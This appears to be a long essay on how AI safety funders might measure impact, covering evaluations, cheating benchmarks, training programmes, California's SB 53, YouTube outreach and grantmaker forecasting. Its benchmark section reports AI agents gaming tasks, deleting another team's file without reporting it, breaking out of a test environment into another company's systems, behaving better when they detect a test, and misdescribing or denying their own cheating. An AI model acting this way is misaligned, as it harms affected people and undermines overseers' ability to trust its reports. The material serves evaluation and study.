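Even a clear answer would establish only an outcome. Zinner says Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of the threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to record critical AI development work and monitor insiders, including AI systems, for dangerous behaviour. A donor can check later risk reports to see whether Anthropic does this sooner than planned. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

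METR could reasonably object that changing Anthropic's mind is the wrong test, because it describes its purpose as informing the public. There is some evidence that it did. Mowshowitz observed that many people came to expect faster progress after reading the assessment, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A funder could measure this effect by collecting forecasts from a fixed panel shortly before and after publication.

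However, a change in belief is only useful if the new belief is more accurate, and readers had limited ways to check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

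In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) promised that each of its lines of work would "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking". A funder could count the companies that give an evaluator access, but a high count could equally mean that the evaluator is agreeable, since those companies decide whom to invite and give METR free use of their models. METR's blunt review in May suggests that it hasn't softened its criticism of them. A better measure would include findings that a company disputed, and what the company did about them.

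### Can cheating rates show whether the field is improving?

The proxies discussed so far each apply to a single grantee. A funder might prefer an indicator for the whole field that shows whether AI systems are becoming better behaved, much as road deaths indicate how safe a country's roads are. One plausible candidate is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies a task's scoring criteria while violating the task's intent.

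The test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large are not noise, but small ones might be. With five runs of each scenario there would be 125 runs, and a score of 0.8% would mean that Astra cheated once. Some scenarios evidently have several variants, so the real number of runs is higher, but the gap between Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is still weak evidence that Astra cheats less.

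The title of Cawley (2026) quotes the usual reason for counting such small offences: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some support for this in an Anthropic finding from August, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), that models which learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

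The safetywashing question applies here too, because an agent that can do a task properly has less need to cheat. The seven lowest cheating rates belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than the open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Anyone with a general capability score for each of the 20 models could calculate the correlation between capability and cheating. With so few models, it would have to exceed about 0.44 in either direction to stand out from chance.

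#### Models that recognise the test

A model may also have a low cheating rate because it detects that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without that statement. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% of runs with the statement and 57% without it.

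This doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 hides bad behaviour from testers. The extra sentence may have told the model what the user wanted, much as Hoang's definition did in the chess experiment. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. After a reader's comment, peralice also withdrew the post's original title, which had described the model as paranoid. Under either explanation, if a newer model adjusts its behaviour to signs of a test and an older one doesn't, a fall in the measured rate will overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

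Different tests of the same behaviour also give different results. In Gray Swan's results, Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1%. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The group nearly drew the wrong conclusion from its benchmark, because Fable 5.2 scored close to zero in most environments and the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

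Testers also cannot rely on asking models whether they cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both human inspectors and AI judges can miss cheating, and builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. Testers could also run every scenario with and without an explicit statement that it is a test, and publish the gap between the two rates as well as the rate itself. In peralice's experiment, the gap was 27 points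 for Fable 5.2 and four for Fable 5.1. A funder should trust a falling rate more when the gap is small.

An index for the field would also need weights. If 90% of tasks go to a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and 10% go to one that cheats 62.8% of the time, agents cheat on 7% of tasks. The simple average of the two models' rates is 31.8%. The weighted figure is closer to what users experience, but it could improve because customers switched models, even if no model got better.

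Low rates can also mislead about misuse. In the tracker, 1.4% of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons get past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Behaviour scores are therefore most useful for narrow comparisons on private tasks, such as the same model before and after a new training method, with the test-recognition gap reported. They are a poor measure of what donors have achieved, because developers train the models and one developer's products can cover most of the range of scores, as Google's do. If the average improved next year, it would still be unclear how much philanthropy had contributed.

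### What does a training programme add?

Training programmes produce the tidiest numbers in the field. Coefficient Giving reports that BlueDot Impact's online courses have reached more than 4,500 people, whom it describes as "enrolled" in a heading and as "trained" in the text below. People often abandon online courses, so the two figures may differ. If 60% finished, for example, BlueDot trained about 2,700 people. Advertising or an easier application form will also raise enrolment without improving the course. Some of BlueDot's former students now work at the United Nations, the British institute and large AI companies, but it is impossible to say what the course contributed without knowing how many would be there anyway.

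The mentoring programme MATS measures something closer to the goal. It reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving, which repeats the figure, doesn't say what share of alumni MATS has job information for. If, for example, 60% of alumni had answered a survey and 80% of those worked in the field, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The 80% also includes people at AI companies, and donors disagree about whether some of those jobs reduce risk.

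The more serious problem is that MATS selects talented people who want to work on AI safety, and many of them would enter the field without it. Its placement rate therefore reflects both selection and training. The rate can also rise while the programme becomes less useful. If MATS replaced its riskier candidates with people who already had job offers, it might place nearly all its participants without changing their careers.

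In a hypothetical example, a programme spends $3 million on 100 participants, and 80 of them find jobs in the field, at a cost of $37,500 each. If 65 of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added 15 researchers at $200,000 each, more than five times the first figure. That may still be a good price.

The easiest way to estimate the missing number is to ask participants what they would have done without the programme. Arb Research used a similar approach in 2024 for AI Safety Camp, a cheaper, mostly online programme, and estimated the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Such estimates depend heavily on the answers of participants, who usually liked the programme and can't easily imagine the career they would otherwise have had. It would be better to ask every applicant for a fallback plan before anyone knows who has been accepted.

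Rejected applicants make a better comparison, particularly those who only just missed a place, because they have similar ambitions and nearly the same scores as those admitted. An even stronger method is to hold a lottery among borderline candidates, so that only chance separates the two groups. Detecting a difference between 80% and 65% would take about 135 people in each group, by the same formula that gave 148,000 years of observation for a catastrophe. A programme that gave 15 places a round by lottery among 30 borderline candidates would reach that number after nine rounds. Several programmes could reach it much sooner by pooling their data.

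A lottery would sometimes make programmes turn away a candidate they slightly preferred, though they lose little by this if staff can barely rank the borderline group. The result would apply only to borderline candidates, and the best ones may gain more or less from training. Some rejected candidates would join another programme, so the comparison would measure what this programme adds to the alternatives, not the effect of training in general. For a donor deciding whether to fund an extra 15 places, borderline candidates are mostly the right group to study, and the alternatives are mostly the right comparison.

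It would not show whether the field had grown. If employers have a fixed number of jobs, a graduate who gets one takes it from someone else. Suppose the programme places 15 more of its participants than it otherwise would have, but ten of those jobs would have gone to equally good outsiders. The field has then gained five researchers, at a cost of $600,000 each. Displacement would be smaller if employers are shorter of people than of money, which may be the case with funders such as Coefficient Giving expanding quickly. Funders can check by asking the organisations they support how many positions they couldn't fill, and how much better the person they hired was than the next candidate.

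## What can be measured in policy and public communication?

A policy group cannot measure its effect by random assignment, as a training programme can when it fills its last places by lottery, because there is only one California legislature to lobby. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who once ran policy for a US senator, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that funders may do better to assess organisations over many years than to assess single campaigns. They suggested judging each organisation by how well it adapts and how seriously policymakers take it.

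### Judge the campaign or the organisation?

Teles and Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Supporters of both worked for a decade or more, spent heavily, won over businesses and settled on a policy in advance. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, while the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor, and the difference may have been mainly luck.

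Copying successful campaigns wouldn't help much either, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls used to demonstrate mass support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. Public-interest lawsuits became somewhat less effective after the 1970s as their targets learned to counter them.

Wins are also too rare to show much about a group's skill. Suppose a good group has a 10% chance each year of getting a major bill passed, a mediocre group has a 5% chance, and a donor starts out thinking the group it funds is equally likely to be either. After five years without a win, the donor should still think there is a 43% chance that the group is good. With one win in those five years, that chance would be only 62%. Teles and Schmitt distrust interim goals as a substitute, because a modest first law can satisfy politicians, exhaust campaigners and alert the opposition.

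Several groups will also claim to be the decisive force behind any new law, and some of the real contributors may never have worked on it. In the health care case, these contributors included academics at Dartmouth College who studied medical costs and organisers who campaigned for progressive candidates in general.

Teles and Schmitt would therefore ask whether a group recruits good people, gathers intelligence and changes its tactics when they stop working. They want grant officers to read what grantees write and to follow the politics closely, as the staff of many conservative foundations did. They also want funders to judge their grants as a portfolio and to check whether victories last. Airline deregulation survived, for example, while the US tax reform of 1986 was gradually undone.

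This is good advice, but a group's standing is hard to measure. Teles and Schmitt concede that advocates judge rivals too harshly and friends too kindly, and that all have reason to exaggerate their own importance. A group can also earn a good reputation with officials by never asking them for anything difficult.

Consultants who assess advocacy replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they have tools other than randomised trials. They help clients write down how they expect change to happen, then find out which assumptions were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the same magazine, describes a framework that supplements expert judgement by scoring campaigns on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions. Studying a single campaign is still worthwhile if it provides evidence about the skill of the people who ran it.

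### Two ways to trace influence

*Contribution analysis*, which John Mayne of Canada's national audit office developed around 2000, tests whether a programme plausibly helped to cause a result. It doesn't try to calculate the programme's share. An assessor takes six steps:

1. State the result and the grantee's claimed part in it.
2. Write down the theory of change, its assumptions, and whatever else could have produced the result.
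3. Collect the existing evidence for each step in the chain.
4. Write the story of the grantee's contribution and mark the points a sceptic would doubt.
5. Look for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, or drop the claim.

In *process tracing*, a method from political science, the investigator lists rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. A *hoop test* looks for a trace that must exist if the explanation is right. For example, a burglar must have been in town on the night of the burglary, so an alibi clears a suspect, but being in town proves very little. A *smoking gun* is a trace that would be very surprising under any other explanation. Finding one nearly confirms the explanation, but a correct explanation may not have left one. Most evidence is weaker than either and only makes an explanation more or less likely.

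Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that its grantee's draft shaped a bill. If the draft did shape it, there is a 60% chance that a distinctive phrase from the draft survives in the bill. If it didn't, there is a 5% chance that the phrase appears anyway. Finding the phrase raises the funder's estimate from 30% to 84%, and failing to find it lowers the estimate to 15%.

The two methods work well together, because process tracing can supply the new evidence that contribution analysis calls for in its fifth step.

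### Who caused SB 53?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who report safety concerns. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. They were its *sponsors*, which in California means outside groups that help to develop and promote a bill. The list of registered supporters in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) has 56 entries, but three of them are Encode under different names, and another is the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that had already stopped operating.

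| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 8 | The bill covers only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster; the three sponsors already back it |
| May 28 | The Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| June 17 | Experts appointed by Newsom after his veto publish their final report |
| July 9 | Wiener announces that he will add transparency rules |
| September 5 | Amendments narrow the bill |
| September 12–13 | The Assembly passes it, 45–7, and the Senate accepts the changes, 29–8 |
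| September 29 | Newsom signs it |

On the day of the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the law as the conclusion of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors. A donor might read this as claiming both that the sponsors worked on the bill throughout and that it would have failed without them. The first claim passes a hoop test, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) named the same three groups in April. The second competes with several other explanations for why the bill became law.

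The strongest rival explanation for the bill's transparency rules is the influence of the governor's expert group. Newsom had already written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted". The sponsors were already at work in April, when the bill contained no transparency rules, and Wiener announced the rules about three weeks after the experts reported. Encode AI (2025), one of the sponsors, acknowledged that the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations, and the Economic Security Project (2025), an affiliate of another sponsor, described the law in similar terms. Groups seldom volunteer evidence against their own importance, so these statements deserve some weight. But the sponsors also had a tactical reason to make them, since a governor may be happier to sign a bill that looks like his own idea. They may even have deliberately waited for the report.

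The experts' report doesn't explain the whole law, either. It stressed independent checks on developers, but the September amendments removed the bill's independent audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". In the public record, the bill's opponents have the best-documented influence on the final text.

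An evaluator must also rule out two other explanations. Wiener had already carried SB 1047, and might have written much the same bill with other sponsors. AI companies may also have had little reason to fight it. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* identifies Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. If so, the law mainly stops developers from abandoning those practices. Philanthropy helped to create some of them through earlier work on if-then policies, so a donor may have contributed to SB 53 through a different grant.

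A funder could learn more by asking the sponsors for private records, such as their dated drafts, their comments on amendments and their correspondence with Wiener's staff. State lobbying filings would help show who spent money on the bill, but not whether the spending worked. The funder should look for a distinctive clause that opponents disliked and the experts had not proposed. One candidate is the rule that large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Finding that rule in a sponsor's draft from the spring would be nearly conclusive evidence that the sponsor influenced the clause. The funder could also ask the opponents' lobbyists which groups gave them the most trouble, since they have little reason to overstate the sponsors' influence.

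Without such records, a funder can still reasonably conclude that the three sponsors chose a viable bill and stayed with it through two major rewrites. That is evidence of the kind of skill Teles and Schmitt care about. It doesn't show that California would have no such law without them, and a funder has no basis for assigning them a percentage of the credit.

Evidence about the law's effects will begin to arrive in 2027, when the state must start publishing annual anonymised summaries of serious incidents and whistleblower reports. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or that developers are becoming more honest.

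### Should funders count meetings?

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws until its money ran out in 2025. He criticised the lack of written criteria among the grantmakers who had turned the group down, and suggested several things they could count.

| Green-Lowe's measure | What a high count is evidence of | How a group could inflate it |
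|---|---|---|
| Meetings with politicians | Access | Meet junior staff who have no say |
| Events that draw politicians | Interest in the topic, or in the speaker | Invite a celebrity |
| Favourable mentions in mainstream news | Usefulness to journalists | Comment on everything |
| Endorsements in congressional press releases | A politician's willingness to be seen with the group | Ask only friendly offices |
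| Edits to bills, weighted by importance | Drafters' acceptance of its wording | Propose changes that everyone already wants |

For work outside Congress, he suggested counting edits to regulations and executive orders, and citations of a group's briefs in court opinions.

One reader objected that funders can assess advocacy in much finer detail than Green-Lowe had implied. His reply, which convinced the reader, was that he had spoken too loosely and that such assessment is possible but takes deliberate effort, because AI policy has no agreed measure like the number of malaria cases.

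A grantmaker raised a harder objection based on Goodhart's law, that if funders reward meetings, groups will arrange hundreds of them with people who don't matter. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well, and adding criteria until the total approximates what the funder wants. He compared this to hygiene inspections, where restaurants know what inspectors will check but the easiest way to pass is to be clean.

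The comparison with restaurants is limited because inspectors already know that dirty dishes make people ill, while funders are still trying to find out how much a meeting does to change a vote. Unlike restaurants, policy groups also have opponents who work to make their efforts less effective.

Meeting counts may even rank groups in the wrong order. Charbel-Raphael (2026), co-founder of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues in *The invisible side of AI governance* that two or three people in the executive branch make the decisions that matter in France. He would rather brief them than persuade the whole parliament. A group that briefed 140 legislators would have a much higher count. He thinks briefing many legislators makes more sense in Britain, where governments depend on parliament. With SB 53, one well-chosen senator mattered more than dozens of courtesy visits could have.

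A funder can use counts to check whether a group did what it promised, and a lobbying group that holds no meetings is probably in trouble. A funder with 30 policy grantees could test whether the counts are useful for more than this by checking whether this year's meetings predict next year's edits to bills, after adjusting for group size, since bigger groups have more of both.

#### Putting odds on outcomes

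Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, wants funders to ask about outcomes instead. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, he describes a grant report that presented 20 policy recommendations as an achievement. When pressed, the grantee admitted that only four had been even partly adopted.

Lewars's firm has grantees name a handful of outcomes and estimate the probability of each before they receive funding. A climate advocacy group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a federal loan subsidy, a 60% chance of preserving tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power, and a 65% chance of seeing Congress pass a bill to speed up permits. The exercise takes about half a day and prevents a group from picking its one success from a long list afterwards.

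Lewars is right that asking groups for forecasts takes little effort and that funders should do it more. But this tests whether a group can forecast events, not whether it influences them. A funder could also ask for the probability of each outcome if the group did nothing. Nobody can score that second forecast, but it makes explicit how much difference the group claims it will make. A group that says it will raise a bill's chances from 10% to 30% is claiming much more influence than one that says it will raise them from 28% to 30%.

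The scores will also be noisy. If a perfectly calibrated group gives each of ten independent targets a 30% chance, it will usually meet between one and five of them. Political targets are rarely independent, since one election can cause most of them to fail.

### Influence that nobody sees

Charbel-Raphael says that about 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible to the public and consists largely of memos and letters to a single policymaker. He guesses that about 90% of policy work inside governments is invisible. In one case, a UNESCO working group's draft report on "red lines" for AI covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave. CeSIA wrote a section on behaviour, and the group included it.

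Officials accept help like this partly because the helper is discreet. Lewars, citing the think tank Future Matters, warns that publicly claiming credit can ruin a group's most important relationships. Funders who reward visible wins therefore favour the groups with the least to lose by claiming credit. They also encourage groups to issue a press release whenever a bill passes, and to focus on legislatures and newspapers rather than ministries. Charbel-Raphael asks funders to correct for this bias, and his argument is sound even though he runs the kind of organisation that would benefit.

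Secrecy can also protect a group that achieves nothing. Lewars says advocates often tell him their work cannot be tracked, and that he has never found this to be true. The two views are compatible, because work can be hidden from the public without being hidden from the funder. A funder could send one trusted person to read a random sample of a group's memos in confidence, compare them with later official texts, and call the recipients. Lewars finds that calling congressional staff works surprisingly well. The caller should ask whose advice the office used before mentioning the grantee.

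Even adopted wording can be a misleading measure of a group's influence. Charbel-Raphael's main measure is the number of official documents that cite CeSIA's recommendations in ways that will change policy. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI objects that officials cite what they already find acceptable, so a group can raise its count by asking for less. One remedy is to have an outside specialist estimate, before the lobbying starts, how likely each change is to happen anyway. A group would then get more credit for the less likely changes.

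### The price of a viewer minute

Public communication looks easier to measure, because YouTube counts the viewers. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to turn those counts into a price. They hoped to take a first step towards an AI safety equivalent of the charity assessor GiveWell, and invented a unit for the purpose:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

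They then divided the result by the cost of the videos, including the value of unpaid time and subtracting income from advertising.

The first three terms are data, or estimates where creators didn't supply any. The other three are weights that the assessor chooses:

- **Audience** is 1 for a random human being and normally lies between 0.1 and 100. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
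- **Fidelity** measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. It normally lies between 0.01 and 10.
- **Message** runs from −1 to 1, according to how closely the video matches what the assessor wants people to hear.

Abramovitch set the weights after watching many videos, talking to Chen and asking roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they followed. All of them named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch therefore gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, compared with 4 for the animated channel Rational Animations.

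Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best performers included AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, both of which earn money from their videos. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch videos would buy 10 ordinary minutes per dollar and promoting a video on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after an adjustment for its mostly American audience.

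#### What the critics found

The creators soon disputed the data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos for TikTok, recalculated his score as 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Part of the gap came from viewing figures that he said were too low by a factor of ten. The rest came from costs, because Trazzi counted four paid weeks and Abramovitch insisted on including the unpaid weeks. Miles estimated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, mainly because it left out his videos for another channel and overestimated his funding. Chen replied that the funding figure was meant to include the income Miles had given up.

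The weights are a bigger problem than the data. The weights for audience and fidelity can each vary a thousandfold within their normal ranges, so together they can change a score by a factor of a million. Views per dollar varied much less. Michael Dickens, a reader, calculated them for ten channels and got figures from 1 to 217, with the second highest at 36. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7, and a funder can't determine from the data which of them is right.

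The choice of unit also affects which videos rank highest. Another reader, Jeff Kaufman, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The formula gives the hour-long video 20% more credit if everyone watches to the end. Ranked by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account comes first by a wide margin. Abramovitch defended counting minutes by asking when anyone had acted on a video of a minute or less. The question is fair, but neither side had data on what viewers did after watching.

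#### How far can a made-up unit go?

Publishing rough numbers prompted creators to post better ones, including budgets and viewing figures that donors had rarely seen. One reader was amazed to learn that Rational Animations had spent more than $4 million. As with estimates of risk reduction, the guesses largely cancel out in comparisons between close substitutes, such as two channels that make 20-minute explainers for similar viewers. They still affect comparisons between a channel and a lobbying group, which is the kind Abramovitch eventually hopes to make.

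A funder has to survey the audience to get closer to measuring an outcome. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers, surveys people about AI risk after they have seen its material. Its founder told Abramovitch and Chen that 22% of them lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. People who take part in a survey probably pay closer attention than ordinary readers, and may guess which answer the researchers want. A comparison group that saw unrelated material would help with the guessing problem.

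Such a measure could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one channel gets 20 viewers per dollar and changes the minds of 1% of them, while another gets 5 viewers per dollar and changes the minds of 8%. The first spends $5 per changed mind and the second spends $2.50, even though the first gets four times as much viewing time per dollar if viewers of both watch for the same length of time.

When Chen introduced the study, he disclosed that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund, his funding platform, and that Manifund might support more of them, perhaps through a fellowship at Mox, a venue. Mox now advertises a paid fellowship for 20 new creators by citing a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, which it calls "remarkable efficiency". That figure is an average for established channels, but donors to the fellowship would be funding beginners, most of whom may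 never find an audience of that size.

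## How reliable is the judgement of grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch used his own judgement to set the weights for YouTube audiences. Most AI safety grants depend on similar judgements that aren't expressed as numbers. A grantmaker reads a proposal, talks to the applicant and a few people who know the work, and recommends an amount. Funders defend this practice openly, and some have published evidence about how well it works.

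### The case for long shots

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky argued for *hits-based giving*, in which a few large successes can justify a portfolio of grants that mostly fail. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another of the same size that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising because they have the same expected value. But he suspected that much of the best philanthropy consists of long shots, because ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal usually have funding already. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

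Karnofsky was prepared to relax several common safeguards. He would not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a complete written justification, because those requirements might have excluded great past successes. He wanted few people to make each decision, since a compromise among many is usually defensible but seldom extraordinary. He would also take advice from friends who shared his outlook, if he disclosed the ties and looked hard for counterarguments. He admitted that such a funder would often look overconfident and underinformed, and would run a real risk of being both.

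The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Coefficient Giving tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs that are easy to assess. It suspects that it overestimates more often than it underestimates, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It also names some disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the proposed funding.

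Nan Ransohoff defends judgement for a different reason. In her essay on the coming AI money, she argues that the measurement tools of earlier philanthropy fit some future questions badly, and that donors will need taste and good judgement. She was mainly thinking of human flourishing. Jackson Dahl's *Nan Ransohoff on The Future of Philanthropy*, a summary of an interview with her, lists meaning, beauty and life after abundance as the subjects that cost-benefit analysis can't handle.

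AI safety is a different kind of problem. When a donor pays for a beautiful building, people's response to it is a large part of what the donor wanted. Whether a safeguard will stop a dangerous model doesn't depend on anyone's response, and a grantmaker with excellent taste can be wrong about it. Ransohoff's argument therefore carries over only if experienced grantmakers notice things that the available measures miss, such as whether a researcher is asking the right question, and if what they notice predicts results. The weakness of the measures doesn't establish either point, because judgement could be just as weak. (Governance is a partial exception, since choosing between safety and freedom is partly a question of values.)

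Grantmakers at Open Philanthropy made one impressive judgement in 2015, when they began funding AI safety while most people considered the risks speculative. Cari Tuna, whose money they were spending, told Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she didn't fully share their urgency at first and relied on people she trusted. The grantmakers were right that AI would soon matter a great deal, but judging where a technology is heading is a different skill from picking grants that make AI safer. Tuna admits that it can be hard to tell beforehand whether a grant is a sensible risk or guesswork.

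### Why a track record is so slow to help

Counting a grantmaker's successes may reveal little about its judgement when successes are rare. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million, and each has a 1% chance of producing $300 million of value. The expected return is $300 million, three times the cost. The chance that all 100 grants fail is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, compared with 61% for a funder whose grants are half as likely to succeed.

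The table assumes a donor who begins with even odds on which of the two funders this is.

| Successes in 100 grants | Chance for the better funder | Chance for the worse funder | Donor's new probability that this is the better funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% | 38% |
| One | 37% | 30% | 55% |
| Two | 18% | 8% | 71% |
| Three or more | 8% | 1% | 85% |

After spending $100 million without a single success, the donor's confidence has fallen only from 50% to 38%. To tell the two funders apart by the usual statistical standards, the donor would need to see about 4,700 grants from each. A grantmaker who makes 20 grants a year would take more than 230 years to make that many. Coefficient Giving has made over 6,000 grants since 2014, but they cover causes as different as malaria and housing.

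Fewer grants are needed to tell two funders apart if success is more common. With success rates of 10% and 5%, about 430 grants from each funder would be enough, and 100 failures in a row would be strong evidence against either. Karnofsky's example used 10%. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told an audience at Asterisk that perhaps 1% of bets generate the value of a whole portfolio, which is closer to the rate in the table. A funder should state in advance which rate it expects, because otherwise it can excuse almost any run of failures.

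AI safety grants also tend to share assumptions, such as the belief that today's models resemble the dangerous ones of the future. If a shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and 2% of grants succeed if it is true and none if it is false, the average success rate is 1%. But the chance that 100 grants all fail is 57%, compared with 37% if each grant had an independent 1% chance of success.

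All of this assumes that people can recognise a success. Berger looks for apparent hits and scrutinises them as a journalist would. Suppose one grant in 100 is a real hit, and reviewers spot a real hit 80% of the time but mistake an ordinary grant for a hit 2% of the time. For every 100 grants, they will announce an average of 0.8 real hits and about two false ones, so more than two thirds of the announced hits will be false. Later data would expose many of these mistakes in carbon removal or vaccines, but in AI safety they could go undetected for decades. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to count the hits.

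History is weaker evidence for grantmakers' judgement than funders tend to suggest. FreakTakes, a newsletter on research funding, recommends that AI donors imitate Warren Weaver, who took over the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. Weaver put about 80% of the division's budget into molecular biology for about two decades. In the first five years, many key experiments were never run or barely worked. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel laureates, 15 of whom had received Rockefeller money, on average about two decades before the prize.

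Weaver's programme had little to show by 1937, and an impatient board would have ended it then and lost its later results. But a bad programme would also have had little to show by that point. FreakTakes chose Weaver because his programme succeeded, and a fair test would also include foundation officers who backed one field for 20 years and got nothing. The 15 laureates are also weaker evidence of his judgement if Rockefeller money reached most of the good laboratories in a small field.

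### How well do grantmakers forecast?

A funder can test its grantmakers' judgement much sooner on smaller predictions. Open Philanthropy's internal write-ups include an optional section for these. One grantmaker gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by January 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results for the whole organisation, which funds many causes besides AI. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 743 as true or false.

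Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, except when they were almost certain. Only slightly more than half of the predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true, although there were just eight of these. Prieto later ran further checks on the whole set and found weak evidence of general overconfidence.

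Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by saying 50% about every coin toss. The *Brier score* also depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

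Open Philanthropy's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217. Prieto attributes this modest result to low *resolution*, the ability to separate what will happen from what won't. The staff's resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, about what they would have got by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69% coming true in one and 31% in the other. That is better than guessing, but by less than one might expect from people who had just investigated the grants. They usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, and Prieto wasn't sure that spending more time would be worthwhile.

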